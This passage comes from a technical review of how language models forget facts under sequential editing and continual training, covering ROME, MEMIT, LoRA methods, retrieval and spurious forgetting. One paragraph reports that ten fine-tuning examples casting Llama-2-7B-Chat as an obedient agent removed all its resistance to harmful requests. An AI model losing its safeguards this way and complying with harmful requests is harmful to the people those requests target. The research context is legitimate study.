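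Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They repeated the test with a paraphrase of the prompt to see whether the edit depended on the exact wording, and they also tested related subjects whose answers should not have changed. About every ten edits, they retested the earlier successful edits and ran four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

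With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until the model suddenly broke, after about 100 edits in some runs and about 1,000 in others. Before that, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, got more neighbouring facts wrong and scored lower on the four GLUE tasks. When it broke, it lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do any of those tasks, and new edits stopped working.

Models edited with MEMIT went through the same two phases more slowly. They forgot about a third as many earlier edits as models edited with ROME, and GPT-J began to collapse only after about 1,400 edits. GPT-J's GLUE scores fell little before that, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

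The edited layer's distance from its original weights followed the same course, rising gradually and then jumping. For ROME, Gupta and colleagues traced the jump to individual edits, which they called disabling edits. A disabling edit ruined the model even when it was the first edit made. On average, it moved the layer by $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ on their scale, about 400 times as far as a normal edit ($8.2 \times 10^{-7}$).

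### Why edit success hid the slow loss

An editing method can have a success rate near 100% and still cause severe forgetting, because the success rate measures only the newest fact, immediately after its edit. These measurements form the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, while forgetting appears further down each column. In Gupta and colleagues' baseline, which fine-tuned the same layer on each fact in turn, new edits also succeeded almost every time, but the model retained only a handful of earlier ones at any moment.

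The test is also lenient. It checks whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one, but both could still be unlikely. Results also depend on wording. In a check on zsRE, another popular dataset, the researchers inserted facts as answers to questions, and in about 70% of cases the model failed to give the same answer when it had to complete a sentence. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that some tests also inflate scores by feeding the model the correct words of the answer so far while it predicts the next word. Without this help, every method scored lower, and the weaker methods lost the most.

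### The programming error behind ROME's collapse

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause of the disabling edits and found nothing wrong with ROME's mathematics. The fault was in the published code. ROME is supposed to use a key $k$ averaged over several versions of the prompt, each with some random text in front, so that the edit also works in other contexts. In two places the code used the key of the bare prompt instead. With $k^o$ for that key, it computed

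$$\Delta = (v - Wk^o)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k^o}.$$

Using two different keys could be disastrous because the denominator can then come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous. In the intended formula, the same key appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$, so the denominator is always positive. The faulty $\Delta$ times $k^o$ still equals exactly $v - Wk^o$, so the model returns the new answer to the bare prompt. An edit could therefore pass the success test while ruining the model's other outputs.

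Using the averaged key throughout removed the collapse. The table compares the original and corrected code on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, both with each edit made to a fresh model and with all edits made in sequence to one model. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50%.

| Test | Original, separate edits | Corrected, separate edits | Original, in sequence | Corrected, in sequence |
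|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 99.9% | 99.7% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Paraphrase | 96.3% | 99.1% | 59.1% | 96.2% |
| Neighbouring facts | 75.8% | 80.6% | 52.1% | 59.5% |

The corrected version looks excellent on the first two rows, but its score on neighbouring facts falls from 80.6% to 59.5% when the edits accumulate, which is most of the way to chance. Fixing the code removed the abrupt failure, but *Rebuilding ROME* also reports that performance on general tasks still declined gradually over long sequences and that the edits themselves grew larger.

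### Collapse without a faulty edit

MEMIT's collapse needs a different explanation because it depended on earlier edits. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli started with the edit that had broken the model, the model did not collapse.

Liu and colleagues studied this kind of accumulation in newer models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later editor that projects each change away from the directions ordinary text uses, failed within 2,000 edits made one at a time. A single joint calculation with all 10,000 facts still worked. As with the addition facts of 1989, the model had room for all the facts, and the failure came from learning them in sequence.

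They explain the difference by how far the weights can move after $t$ edits. Original MEMIT does not account for earlier edits, so if each edit moves the weights by at most $c$, $t$ edits can move them by up to $ct$. This worst case requires the changes to point in the same direction, as in the aligned updates of the linear model.

Some newer editors add the keys of earlier edits to $C$, so the matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits $t$. Its inverse shrinks like $1/t$, which makes each new edit smaller than the last. The upper bound on total drift therefore grows like the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t$, which grows like $\log t$.

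Liu and colleagues propose an editor that, after every edit, reproduces the weights that a joint calculation over all the facts so far would have given. To do this without storing every fact, it keeps a running version of the matrix and takes each new fact's key and target from a saved copy of the original model. The total change is now a sum of $t$ contributions multiplied by an inverse that shrinks like $1/t$, so it stays below a fixed limit. The guarantee is exact for a single layer, but it can fail when editing one layer alters the keys and targets of the next.

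These limits all assume that the keys and errors stay bounded. Liu and colleagues point out that in practice both can grow with the weights. Larger errors lead to larger edits, which move the weights further, and this feedback could plausibly turn slow drift into sudden collapse. In one of their runs, a version of MEMIT that accounted for earlier edits worked until about edit 6,000, when its weights grew sharply and its edit success and accuracy on a sentiment task fell.

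Their own editor avoided a sudden collapse over 10,000 edits, but performance still fell slightly. On Qwen3-8B, success on CounterFact fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The weights in the most affected layer grew by a quarter over the same span.

The direction in which the weights drift matters as well as how far they drift. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the dominant singular directions of its weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix amplifies its input most, and that repeated edits gradually distort them. Filtering out the parts of each edit that interfere with these directions preserved general abilities much better.

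### Sequences of half a million edits

Some editors can handle much longer sequences. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made roughly 20,000 edits in batches of 100. On Mistral-7B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit ended at 0% on all four datasets, while the best editors kept most of the new facts. *HiEdit* (2026) also ran 20,000 edits and found that the methods it used for comparison failed particularly on the earlier edits.

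The editors that did not collapse share a step that Ma, Chen and colleagues call lifelong normalization. Before computing an edit, these methods rescale its gradient using a running mean and variance over all the edits so far. This removes the component that all edits share, so that changes for unrelated facts are nearly at right angles, and it limits the size of the changes. In terms of the linear model, the normalization reduces the correlation between updates.

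Earlier edits can even help later ones. When the researchers skipped the first half of a sequence, the later edits went worse than in the full run because the running averages were based on less data. Without normalization, the model barely learned the edited facts. Its accuracy on them was 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. The paper calls this a "dramatic collapse", but the model had learned little that it could forget.

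Slow loss is still visible at the largest scale. When Ma, Chen and colleagues used their own editor on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on real changes from the database Wikidata was 81% after 17,000 edits and 72% after 500,000. That is a large improvement on a breaking point of 1,400 edits, but it is still a nine-point drop. Some of the drop may be because the two figures cover different sets of facts.

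### Continued training and the number of phases

Instead of editing individual facts, one can continue training a model on text or questions that contain them. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) found an early sign that dividing such training into more phases makes forgetting worse. They trained T5, a language model with 737 million weights, on recent news and tested it on facts that do not change, such as where somebody was born. Its score fell from 24.2% to either 11.9% after one phase of 5,000 steps or 9.4% after two phases of 2,500 steps, each on half of the news.

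The same held for all seven training methods that Jang and colleagues compared. They suggest that one reason may be that the step size started high again at the beginning of each phase. But accuracy with plain training had already fallen to 9.7% after the first phase, and the second phase lowered it little further. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of articles may have caused most of the loss, and Jang and colleagues identify repetition as a critical cause of forgetting. The second phase mattered more with LoRA, lowering accuracy from 14.8% to 13.3%.

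A more recent experiment, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), taught facts through stories in five successive batches. Performance on earlier batches declined modestly, with no sudden collapse.

### Medical updates, week by week

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri et al., 2026) compared editing, continued training and retrieval on the same stream of real updates. Each update is a cancer trial result, such as the finding that one drug combination is inferior to another for a given stage of colon cancer. The main experiment tested five models of 4 to 8 billion weights on 283 results published from 2025 onwards, grouped into 48 weekly batches. Before any update, the models chose correctly between "superior", "inferior" and "no difference" 35% of the time, about the same as guessing.

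After every second batch, the researchers retested a sample of earlier updates. The figures below are changes in accuracy on multiple-choice questions only, in percentage points relative to the unmodified model, averaged over the five models in the study's detailed results.

| Method | What changes | Newest updates | Earlier updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Original weights | −14 | −19 |
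| MEMIT | Original weights | +11 | −3 |
| GRACE | A lookup table attached to the model | +11 | +13 |
| MEMOIR | A separate memory attached to the model | +47 | +17 |
| LoRA-Merge | LoRA matrices | +39 | +16 |
| O-LoRA | LoRA matrices, pushed to be orthogonal | +49 | +21 |
| SEEKR | LoRA matrices, with replay | +51 | +30 |
| BM25 retrieval | Document collection, searched by words | +4 | +2 |
| Dense retrieval | Document collection, searched by meaning | 0 | +2 |

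Models trained continually with LoRA gained up to about 50 points on new updates and then lost roughly 20 to 30 of those points on older ones, but they still knew the older results better than before the updates began. Keeping the LoRA changes orthogonal did not prevent the loss, and replay only reduced it. Thede, Atri and colleagues argue that replay can do little for largely independent facts, since rehearsing one does not reinforce another. That may not be the whole explanation, because SEEKR's store had room for 200 examples and there were only 283 updates.

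The two editors that rewrite the original weights did worst. On a separate set of general tests, the models lost 79% of their underlying competence with AlphaEdit and 36% with MEMIT, compared with 4 to 5% with the three LoRA methods. These losses came after far fewer edits than in the CounterFact experiments. The medical questions share a fixed format and often concern the same diseases and drugs, so their keys may be unusually alike, which may cause the edits to push the weights in similar directions.

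GRACE forgot nothing, but it had added little usable knowledge to forget. It stores each answer in a lookup table and gained 46 points on questions in their original wording. On paraphrases it gained less than one point, probably because the new wording did not trigger the lookup. None of the twelve methods in the study meaningfully improved a model's ability to compare two treatments in its own words or recommend one.

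Grouping the same updates into 98 daily batches instead of 48 weekly ones made little difference to how well new knowledge carried over to other kinds of question. The comparison doesn't show whether smaller, more frequent updates cause more forgetting, because it covers newly learned results, while the retention figures come from the weekly runs.

### Retrieval as an alternative to changing the weights

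Retrieval adds new facts without changing the model. A search program looks through a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the prompt, so adding a fact only requires adding a document. Because the model is unchanged, its general abilities cannot decline. In the medical experiment, results on both new and old updates stayed within about four points of the unmodified model.

That stability also means that the models learned almost nothing from retrieval, mainly because the search often missed the right document. For the standard question, the right document was among the first three results 40% of the time with word search and 27% with search by meaning. For open requests to recommend a treatment, which do not name the drugs in the trial, the figures were 0% and 3%. When the researchers put the correct comparison in the prompt, accuracy on the standard question rose by 53 to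 65 points, so these small models could use the information once they had it.

Search was much more accurate when the document collection started empty than when it started full of older trials. Old knowledge can therefore interfere with new knowledge even when no weights change. An outdated or irrelevant document is easier to remove than a change spread over millions of weights, but a growing collection still needs maintenance.

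Retrieval does better when the right document is easier to find. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. A typical question names its subject, such as "Which continent is Krasnodar a part of?" On this benchmark, retrieval could outperform the specialised editors available at the time, as could continued fine-tuning combined with model merging (averaging the weights of different versions).

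## Twenty invented facts taught one at a time

It is hard to tell whether a model already knew a real fact before an update or could guess it from related knowledge. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, avoids this problem by teaching models invented facts. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts, like this one, contradict common sense, so a model that relies on it will answer incorrectly.

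The main experiments use Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion weights. For each of the twenty facts, O'Neill trains a new pair of LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$, together called an adapter, and adds their product to the model's weights before training on the next fact.

### Five kinds of question

Each fact comes with questions of five kinds. The examples below are for Zorvathine.

| Type | Example question | Correct answer |
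|---|---|---|
| Recall | State Zorvathine's unusual temperature property. | Cooling it below −10 °C melts it |
| Paraphrase | What phase change occurs when Zorvathine becomes colder than −10 °C? | Melting |
| Application | How would you liquefy a solid sample of Zorvathine? | By making it colder than −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a solid Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen without melting? | No |
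| Counterfactual | Would cooling solid Zorvathine make it melt or freeze? | Melt |

Recall and paraphrase questions test whether the model can repeat the fact. An application question requires one step beyond repeating it. A composition question also requires outside knowledge, in this case that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. A counterfactual question tests whether the model's answer follows the new fact or the model's usual expectation.

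Suppose someone asks how to liquefy Zorvathine and the model replies only that the metal melts below −10 °C. Lenient grading accepts this reply because it implies the right answer, which is to cool the metal, but strict grading requires the model to state that answer. The difference between lenient and strict accuracy shows how often a model states a fact without applying it to the question.

A program first looks for answers that match the expected one, and is designed to reject "it will not turn blue" when the expected answer is "blue". A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades the rest, and a second model from another family must confirm each answer that passes. A manual check of 60 grades in a later experiment found seven errors, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

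### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill compares two ways of teaching a fact. One repeats the same sentence with two trivial changes to the prompt. The other uses 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked-out consequences and contrasts with what one would normally expect. The table gives strict accuracy right after a model learned a single fact. The last column shows how well the original model did with the fact in its prompt.

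| Question type | Repeated statement | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrase | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | 40% | 60% | 83% |
| Counterfactual | 23% | 50% | 75% |

The model recited a fact better after repetition but was much better at using it after training on varied examples. Repetition ran for 24 training steps and varied examples for 96. The extra steps do not explain the difference, since counterfactual accuracy stayed at 21–23% even after 192 steps of repetition.

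Varied wording alone closed most of the gap between lenient and strict accuracy. In a test on 32 facts, the gap was 27.4 points after training on repeated statements and 5.4 points after training on 24 different recall and restatement prompts, none of which contained a worked conclusion. Repeated statements gave about the same result in Qwen3-8B, though both models are small by current standards.

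*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) also finds that ordinary next-token training can tie a fact to the format of the training text. A 27-billion-parameter model correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions when they used the training text's plain question-and-answer layout, but only 30% when they were in chat format.

### Retention after twenty updates

After the model learned fact 20, O'Neill tested it on facts 1 to 19, using strict grading and all question types except counterfactual. The resulting score is the average of the last row of the accuracy matrix, excluding fact 20.

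| How the model learned each fact | Accuracy on facts 1 to 19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Varied examples | 46% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two forms | 27% and 31% |

An accuracy of 1% is no better than the original model's, which ranged from 1% to 7% depending on the type of question. Repetition had taught the model to recite each fact, but by the end of the sequence it had lost almost all of that ability.

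In the distillation runs, the teacher's prompt contains the fact and the student's does not. The off-policy student trains on fixed text from the teacher, while the on-policy student trains on text it generates itself. The two on-policy forms differ in the direction of the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions. Both on-policy forms retained more than off-policy distillation but less than supervised training on varied examples. Reinforcement learning made almost no progress because the original model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

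Twenty facts is a short sequence compared with the thousands in the editing experiments, and the twenty are all similar in style. A second set of invented facts gave the same pattern, with retention of 2.9% after repetition and 36.8% after varied examples. An earlier version of O'Neill's paper continued to one hundred updates, by which point retention with varied examples had levelled off at 25–28%. The models could still learn new facts after many updates.

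### Which updates cause the loss

O'Neill compared 15 combinations of training data, training method and choice of weights to update. Combinations with a larger gap between lenient and strict accuracy right after learning tended to have lower retention after twenty updates, with a correlation of −0.68. Facts the model can use might be harder to forget, or the later updates might explain the difference equally well, since each sequence used the same teaching method for every fact.

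A crossed experiment separated the two explanations. The model learned each of 24 original facts either by repetition or with varied examples, then learned the same ten later facts in one of those two ways. Running each combination three times gave 288 sequences. The results count only questions that the model answered correctly right after learning the original fact, whichever method was used, so every sequence began at 100%.

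| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repetition raised retention by 37.6 points on average. Making the same change to the original fact had no clear effect on retention (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1).

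In this experiment, leakage came mainly from later updates, and teaching the original fact more thoroughly did not protect it. This agrees with Störk's formula for linear models, which does not depend on how the model learned the old task.

An earlier study seems at first to conflict with these results. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining of the language model OLMo. The model was trained on each passage ten times, either word for word or in paraphrase, and then on the same ordinary text in both cases. It forgot the exact repeats faster. But exact repeats had also raised the probability of the facts more initially, and by the end the improvement was similar for both methods.

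Repeated statements could be so damaging to earlier facts partly because they produce larger updates, and O'Neill did not control for update size. Twenty-four steps on one sentence move the weights further than twenty-four steps on varied examples, and in the linear model damage grows with the square of the distance moved. The updates may also move the weights in similar directions. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) attributes part of forgetting to an error that new facts share, which shifts the internal representations of all the old facts.

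Even when the original fact was in the prompt, so that the model did not need to remember it, accuracy was 45.5 points lower after repeated-statement updates than after varied ones. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a general decline in the ability to answer questions. A few models got stuck repeating text, but leaving out the affected questions only reduced the main effect from 37.6 to 36.8 points. Correcting the seven grading errors raised it to 37.8.

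A smaller crossed experiment in the earlier version, with five original facts and fifteen later ones, also used distillation for the later facts. Repeated statements lowered accuracy on the original facts by 37.0 points, varied examples by 6.7 and on-policy distillation by 1.9, while off-policy distillation raised it by 2.4. Distillation seems to have done much less damage here than in the sequence of twenty facts, possibly because the teacher was always the unmodified original model. A teacher that has already been updated can pass on the damage from those updates.

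### A test of orthogonal LoRA updates

If later updates cause the loss, one possible remedy is to keep them away from the directions that earlier updates used. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA for this purpose. It keeps the earlier adapters fixed, and while training adapter $k$ it adds a penalty to the loss:

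$$\lambda \sum_{i<k} \big\| A_i A_k^\top \big\|^2 .$$

The rows of $A$ are the input directions an adapter responds to. The penalty is zero when the new adapter's directions are all perpendicular to those of earlier adapters, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Wang and colleagues assume that the old directions can substitute for the gradients of old tasks, so developers do not need to store old data or gradients.

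On sequences of 15 language tasks, the method reached a final average accuracy of 69.6%. Training one shared adapter on all the tasks in turn gave 1.6%, while adding a new adapter for each task without any penalty gave 61.2%, so most of the improvement came from using separate adapters.

O'Neill made the stricter comparison, using separate adapters in both cases and the penalty in only one. The penalty reduced average overlap from 0.00760 to 0.00288, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular sets of directions to 1 for identical ones, but did not clearly improve retention.

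The adapters had little overlap for the penalty to remove. The adapted layers of Qwen3-4B take 2,560 numbers as input, and each adapter responds to 16 directions in that space. Two random sets of 16 directions there have an expected overlap of $16/2560 = 0.00625$, and the adapters trained without a penalty were already almost as separate as random ones. *IPA* (2025) suggests a reason, finding that $A$ stays close to its random starting values during LoRA training while $B$ takes up nearly all the task-specific information. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) likewise found no significant benefit from O-LoRA on a sequence of image tasks whose updates were already about 60° apart.

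The linear theory of Evron and colleagues also concerns the angles between the tasks' inputs, whereas O-LoRA controls the angles between adapters. Let $h$ be a layer's input when the model answers an old question. A new update $B_kA_k$ leaves the layer's output unchanged if $A_k h = 0$, but O-LoRA's penalty doesn't require this. If $h = (1, 1)$, for example, one adapter can respond only to the first number and the next only to the second. Their directions are perpendicular, yet the second adapter still changes the output for the old question.

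*Latent-LoRA* (2026) adds that the penalty doesn't restrict $B$, so the outputs of two adapters can interfere even when their input directions are perpendicular. According to *Octopus* (2026), the new update should be perpendicular to the old task's gradient rather than to its adapter. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) comes closer to this condition by choosing, before training, input directions perpendicular to an approximation of the old tasks' gradients. As in the linear model, those gradients are combinations of inputs, so the choice still depends on the old data.

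The O-LoRA result therefore shows that separating adapters is a poor substitute for separating updates from the inputs that old facts use, but it does not refute the linear theory. Another experiment in the earlier version of O'Neill's paper is a more serious problem for the theory. It measured the gradient of the loss on questions about earlier facts and removed from each new update the part that would raise that loss. Retention improved by only 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 5.0), and removing a random part of the same size worked just as well.

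The gradient predicted the immediate effect of the next update, with a correlation of 0.80, but its correlation with forgetting over the whole sequence was −0.26. The approximation works for one small step but became inaccurate over many. The experiment covered only five original facts, so it does not rule out other ways of protecting them.

### Log-probability as a measure of retention

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact completely. To look for remaining traces, O'Neill measured the log-probability $\ell$ that the model gave to the sentence stating the fact, and calculated how much of the original gain was left:

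$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{now}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{taught}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ comes from the original model and $\ell_{\text{taught}}$ from the model right after it learned the fact. A value of 1 means the whole gain remains, and 0 means none of it does. Chang and colleagues had used a ratio of the same form, which they called retainability, to track forgetting during pretraining.

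After the twentieth update, under strict grading, the model failed every question about 54 facts taught by repetition, counting repeated runs separately. A median of 69% of these facts' log-probability gain remained. Training on varied examples produced only three such facts, too few for a useful comparison.

Of 327 wrong answers about the 54 forgotten facts, 225 contained content from a fact the model had learned later. Together with the remaining log-probability, this suggests that the model still stores something about the old fact but now answers questions about it with content from a newer one.

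However, a model can retain 69% of the log-probability gain from learning a fact and still be far too unlikely to produce the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that learning a fact raises the log-probability of its sentence from −40 to −4, and that it later falls to −15.2. About 69% of the gain remains, but the sentence is now roughly 70,000 times less likely than it was right after the model learned it.

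Similar wording could also produce the signal, since learning one invented fact could make other sentences in the same style more likely. After a correction for general drift of this kind in the earlier version of the paper, 57–67% of the gain remained. But the probe uses only one sentence per fact, and its result is indirect. Showing that the forgetting was spurious would also require recovering the correct answers from the model without teaching it the facts again.

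## Forgotten facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) recovered forgotten answers from a language model without training it on the facts again. They call forgetting spurious when performance drops but the underlying knowledge remains.

In their first example, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a standard set, but resisted none after training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. The researchers then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those, which raised its resistance to about 99%. Ten examples can hardly contain everything that the original safety training taught, so much of it had probably survived. But ten examples might also be enough to teach a general habit of refusing, and ruling that out would require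 training a model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals.

### A recovery test with invented people

A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained a language model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of these people, and then on questions about the same people. This question training, called Task 0, only taught the model to answer with facts it had already learned. Task 1 consisted of questions about 20,000 new people, so the model also had to learn the facts about them.

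Accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. Fine-tuning ran for 62,500 steps, so almost all of the drop came in the first 0.24% of training.

To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took versions of the model saved throughout training, briefly trained each one on the questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. This training could remind the model how to answer but gave it no information about the people in the test. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps, and was still 96% for the version at the end of Task 1. An ordinary test would have suggested that the model had lost about nine-tenths of the facts, when at most a few percent were beyond recovery.

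Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its *task alignment*, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. They found that the first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had, and that the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions at that stage. These early steps seemed to undo the training on Task 0, but that doesn't fully explain the loss. Both tasks use the same kind of question, so it isn't obvious why learning to answer it about new people should undo the ability to answer it about old ones.

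### Freezing the bottom layers

In the bottom layers, those nearest the input, the later steps of Task 1 moved the weights in directions almost perpendicular to those of the early steps, and the resulting shifts passed up through the network. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried keeping these layers fixed during Task 1. The table compares the accuracy of this and other methods after Task 1.

| Method | Old people | New people |
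|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Removing the average early update direction (attention layers) | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of examples the model writes itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Subtracting more of it | 30.8% | 95.8% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
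| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing raised accuracy on the old facts from 11% to 44% without any old data. The other methods that used no old data reached at most 22% when they also had to learn the new people almost perfectly. But the recovery test showed that the model still held about 96% of the old facts, so freezing made less than half of the hidden knowledge available. Freezing worked best when training stopped early, once accuracy on the new people had passed 99%.

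A simplified calculation supports the idea. In a network of $L$ linear layers, with weights of size at most $\delta$ and changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ in each layer, the output for an input $X$ shifts by at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X\|.$$

Freezing some layers leaves fewer to contribute to the shift, which lowers the upper limit on its size. The real shift may not get smaller, however, and the limit doesn't measure how well the remaining layers can learn. On ten successive rounds of knowledge editing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing only the lowest layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing the lowest six lowered it to 51%.

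### A collapse that reverses without old data

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Vedant Palit and colleagues, reports that forgotten facts came back without a reminder. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves and used one half for each group, so that, for example, nobody in group A was born in the same city as anybody in group B.

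They then trained the model on 500 new people and never showed it A or B again. In one run, the new people (C) had answers from both halves. In another, the new people (B′) had answers only from the second half, like group B.

Training on C caused slow, steady forgetting, but the model still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps. Training on B′ barely affected group B at first, but recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose again to 93%, and then slowly declined to 75%. Palit and colleagues call this final decline erosion. In a version of the network with only attention layers, recall of A fell as low as 12%. Nothing in the training data could have retaught the model the facts about A, so those that returned must have remained in the model when recall dropped.

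### How one shift hides many facts

To explain this curve, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model that reproduces it. As in knowledge editing, a key represents the question about a person, and the model must turn it into the right answer. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, and $e_i$ is a random vector specific to fact $i$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a real model, keys share structure because, for example, questions about birthplaces are worded similarly.

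A weight matrix $W_1$ turns each key into an internal representation, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization layer rescales $h_i$ to a fixed length, and a second matrix, the readout, turns the result into a score for every possible answer. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

When the model trains on a new fact $b$, the gradient step changes $W_1$ along the key $k_b$. This also moves the representation of any old fact $a$, in proportion to the overlap $k_b \cdot k_a$. With many dimensions, the random vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$ are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. Writing $\bar\delta$ for the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their representations, the old representation moves at the rate

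$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$, so all the old representations move together in the same direction. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

The shift hides facts only if it favours the wrong answers, which is why B′ and C have different effects. The model has learned answers from both halves, so its initial predictions about unfamiliar people are spread over both. The correct answers for B′ are all in the second half, so every new fact pushes probability towards that half. The answers for C are in both halves, so the pushes largely cancel. In the small model, the old representations moved almost as far when the new answers came from both halves as when they came from one, but the push towards one half was only a tenth as strong.

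With B′, the scores of second-half answers rise on every question, including those about group A. In a made-up example, a person in group A was born in Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 8 and Chicago a 5, both from the first half, and gives Denver, from the second half, a 4. If the shift adds 5 points to every second-half city, Denver gets the highest score, 9, but Boston still ranks above Chicago. At the lowest point of the collapse, the attention-only transformer gave the right answer for only 12% of group A facts, but still ranked it first among the first-half answers for 86% of group A facts. Random guessing within a half would be right about 1% of the time. Group B escapes the collapse because the shift raises the scores of its answers together.

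### Why the shift goes back

Because normalization fixes the length of a representation, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift, $\sigma$ the length of the individual part and $d$ the number of entries in a representation. With the simplifying assumption that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts, the shift changes at the rate

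$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

The margins $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measure how much the shared direction and the individual parts, respectively, favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. A negative margin means that the corresponding component favours the current predictions. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of $\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

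At the start, the shared direction helps move the model's guesses to the correct half, so $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive. The individual parts of the new facts still strongly favor wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. Both make the shift grow. The guesses are soon in the correct half, and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ drops to about zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between answers within a half. The shift keeps growing because a larger shared part shrinks the misleading individual parts.

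Eventually the model learns the individual facts about B′, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The large shared part then obscures useful information about the new people, so training shrinks the shared part. This also reduces the shift in the old representations, and the facts about A become readable again. The reversal takes a while because each new fact's own error affects its representation with a weight of only one over the number of new facts, whereas the error they share has weight $\alpha$. In the simulations, with 128 new facts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shared error has 64 times the weight.

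The recovery is incomplete for three reasons. First, the gradient that shrinks the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so the shift stops shrinking before it reaches zero. Second, the readout acquires a bias towards the new answers that nothing reverses. Third, the random parts of the keys are only nearly perpendicular, so each new fact changes each old one slightly and differently. These changes share no direction that later training could reverse, and they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. They cause the erosion, much as uncorrelated updates slowly raise the old loss in a linear model. When the small model got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact.

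### Tests of the mechanism

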